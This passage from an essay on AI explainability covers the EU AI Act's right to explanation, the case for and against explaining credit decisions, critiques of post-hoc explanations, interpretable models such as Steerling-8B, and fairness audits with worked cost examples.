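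The right to explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, whose start date did not change. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for those systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The postponed rules include the provision that classifies systems such as credit scoring and recruitment tools as high-risk, which now starts on 2 December 2027. Even after that date, the amended Act will in most cases apply to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly.

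A company can't avoid the high-risk category by having an employee approve each decision, because the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). An AlgoSoc opinion piece argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. Lenders already have duties under the GDPR and the credit directive, so the uncertainty matters more for decisions such as hiring.

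### The case for explaining every decision

The rule counts only the mistakes that employees correct, but the applicant is often best placed to spot one. Suppose a credit bureau has wrongly recorded a missed payment. The application looks ordinary, so nothing flags it, and an officer who read the explanation would see a sensible reason for refusal. The applicant would recognise the error at once if told that a missed payment had counted against them, but might never suspect it otherwise.

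This is a strong argument for giving a reason to everyone who is refused, and especially for naming the records behind the refusal. It is a weaker argument for explaining favourable decisions, and *Beware* lists people granted credit among those who may not want an explanation.

Explanations can also help with later audits. Discrimination may be invisible in any single decision but clear across 10,000, and by the time someone complains, the bank may have replaced its model. Explanations computed when each decision was made would preserve some evidence. Keeping the inputs and the exact model would preserve more, because an auditor could then investigate questions that nobody had thought of at the time. Fixing the explanation method in advance also helps, because a provider with an interest in the outcome could otherwise choose the explanation that favours it most.

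Explaining every prediction can help people who are trying to cheat the system. In another example from *Beware*, a card company tells customers that it flagged a payment for being a round amount, such as exactly $500. Fraudsters then learn to avoid round amounts. Such a company might give investigators full explanations but tell customers only how to confirm that a payment was genuine.

The bank can get most of the benefits of explaining every decision without having employees read every explanation. It can send each refused applicant an automatic letter and keep records of all its decisions, while its officers read explanations only in the flagged cases. The bank still needs to check the letters, which it can do by rerunning the model with the recommended changes made to each application.

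### Babic and Cohen's case against post-hoc explanations

A more basic objection is that choosing the right predictions to explain does little good if the explanations are the wrong kind. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that post-hoc explanations are "fool's gold". They mainly mean methods like LIME, in which a simple second model imitates the original. They object that such explanations are not unique, come after the fact, and are insincere, meaning they offer a possible reason for the decision without showing it was the actual one.

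To show why this matters, they describe two navy pilots, one flying behind the other. The pilot behind has to anticipate when the leader will slow down. Suppose the leader slowed because of thick cloud but says it was because the gap between the planes had grown too large. Either would have been a good reason. But the next time they meet thick cloud, the pilot behind will not expect the leader to slow, and they may crash. A refused applicant is in a similar position if they plan next year around a reason that played no part in the decision.

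In a second example, a judge gives Black defendants longer sentences and explains each one by the defendant's lack of remorse, but never uses that reason against white defendants. Each explanation seems acceptable on its own, so someone who read them one by one would not notice the unequal treatment. According to Nicholson Price's review in the legal journal Jotwell, Babic and Cohen also point out that people who compare their explanations may discover that the system apparently applied different rules to them, which would damage their trust in it.

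We can fairly demand that an algorithm's stated reasons be its actual ones, because an algorithm can be simple enough to make this possible. Courts accept reasons from human judges that were not their real ones, but Babic and Cohen argue that courts have no choice, because people often don't know their own motives and so can't report them.

They illustrate the point with an imaginary law school that admits an applicant if

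LSAT / 100 + GPA / 2 > 3.5

where the LSAT is an admission test with a maximum score of 180 and the GPA is an average college grade of up to 4. Someone with a GPA of 3.8 and an LSAT score of 155 gets 1.55 + 1.9 = 3.45 and is rejected. The applicant can work out that any LSAT score above 160 would be enough, and needs no second procedure to find this out.

The objection is convincing for explanations that imitate the model, but Babic and Cohen go too far in applying it to post-hoc explanations in general. A counterfactual that the bank has checked by rerunning its model comes after the decision, but it isn't insincere. It states the same kind of fact as the law school's rule, though it covers only one change instead of all of them.

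### Inherently interpretable models

Babic and Cohen do not want the law to require interpretable models everywhere. They accept that a threshold rule is of little use to someone who has to enter 10,000 values into it, and that a general ban on complex models could hold back innovation. They also consider an argument by Dziugaite and colleagues that requiring interpretability can reduce accuracy. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall, and may be less accurate.

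That argument shows only that a loss is possible. Babic and Cohen cite a model with three rules that matched the accuracy of COMPAS, the commercial program for predicting rearrest, on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin expects such results more generally because, when many different models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable. Babic and Cohen therefore propose using an interpretable model unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. In criminal justice and the allocation of scarce organs, they think it may be right to insist on interpretable models even if these are less accurate.

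The invented figures show how a bank could apply this default. A wrong decision costs $500, so each 0.1 percentage point of lost accuracy costs $0.50 per application. Over 20,000 applications this comes to $10,000, slightly less than the $10,500 the bank gained by having officers read the flagged explanations. If a simple model is just as accurate, it is the better choice, since the bank avoids unfaithful explanations and the expense of producing them. If it is one percentage point less accurate, the bank loses $100,000 and would need a stronger reason to accept it. The bank can find out which case applies only by testing on its own data.

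Text and images have long been the hardest cases for interpretable models, because a single word or pixel means little by itself. In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues challenged the assumption that a language model must be opaque to be capable in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that learns by filling in masked text. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens. They then added a layer between the main network and the output to represent these concepts. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, so a user can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

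Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Madsen and colleagues also trained a range of smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer slightly reduced performance, but the reduction did not grow as they increased the computation a thousandfold, and the models' internal concepts matched human ones more closely as computation increased. This is good evidence against the view that interpretability sacrifices more performance as models grow, though the largest commercial models are well beyond the range tested.

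Steerling-8B is interpretable in a weaker sense than the law school's formula. The sum is exact, but the concepts that go into it come from a large neural network that nobody can read directly, and part of each prediction goes through components without a human label. If a bank used such a model to assess applications, an officer might see that the concept "financial distress" favoured a refusal. To find out why the network detected that concept, the officer would still need an attribution to the words of the application. Steerling-8B provides one, and removing words is a fairer test than usual because the model was trained to handle missing text.

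### Testing outcomes and auditing the whole model

Some questions can be answered without explaining any single prediction. A regulator who suspects age discrimination can compare refusal rates and error rates between age groups, or change only the age on thousands of applications and count how many decisions change. Using both tests helps because changing only the age misses the effect of features correlated with age, such as length of time as a customer, while a difference in refusal rates may have a legitimate cause.

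Equal outcomes can still hide unequal treatment, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out. They describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group, such as race or sex. Both get a loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. To put numbers on a similar case, suppose the model calculates

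- 2 × income − 1 × debt for one group
- 3 × income − 2 × debt for the other

and approves anyone who scores at least 0. With an income of 1 and a debt of 1, people in both groups score 1 and get a loan. If the debt rises to 2, the first group scores 0 and still gets a loan, while the second scores −1 and does not.

A test on the original pair would miss the difference, but one that also varied the debt would reveal it. Explanations can't replace such tests. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model reasons fairly, and cite demonstrations in which researchers deliberately made discriminatory models produce innocent-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. Signs of unequal treatment in an explanation are a good reason to investigate, but their absence is poor evidence that the model is fair.

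A global audit examines the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance by checking whether more debt ever lowers the risk score, or by reading a selection of explanations. Its main advantage is that the bank pays for it once per version of the model instead of once per prediction. If an audit costs $20,000 and the bank uses that version for 60,000 applications, the audit costs about 33 cents per application. Fixing a fault found this way can also improve thousands of later decisions, a benefit that the rule for single cases leaves out.

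Random samples are good for finding common faults. If a fault affects 1% of applications, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one affected application, though someone still has to recognise the fault. If it affects one application in 10,000, the chance is only 3%. Finding rare faults requires targeted tests of small groups and complaints from the people affected.

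### Explanation on request

A bank can also wait until an applicant asks for a detailed explanation. If it refuses 6,000 of the 20,000 applicants and 5% of those refused ask for one, officers have 300 cases to read. At $2 each, reading them costs $600, and a careful half-hour review of each would take only 150 hours. This works only if the bank has kept what it needs to recompute the explanation for the original decision.

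A request can be a useful flag because people who know that a record is wrong have more reason to ask. The rule's p is therefore probably higher for applicants who ask than for the average applicant. The conversation also lets the officer find out what the applicant wants to know, which an automatic letter can't do.

This approach can miss people who have been wronged, because they don't always ask for an explanation. People with time, confidence and some knowledge of the system are more likely to ask, and an applicant who received a vague letter may not realise there is anything to question. A short reason in every refusal letter helps applicants judge whether to ask for more. The bank should also review a random sample of the refusals that nobody questioned. If mistakes are as common there as among the refusals that people did question, the bank can't take silence as a sign that its decisions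 were right.
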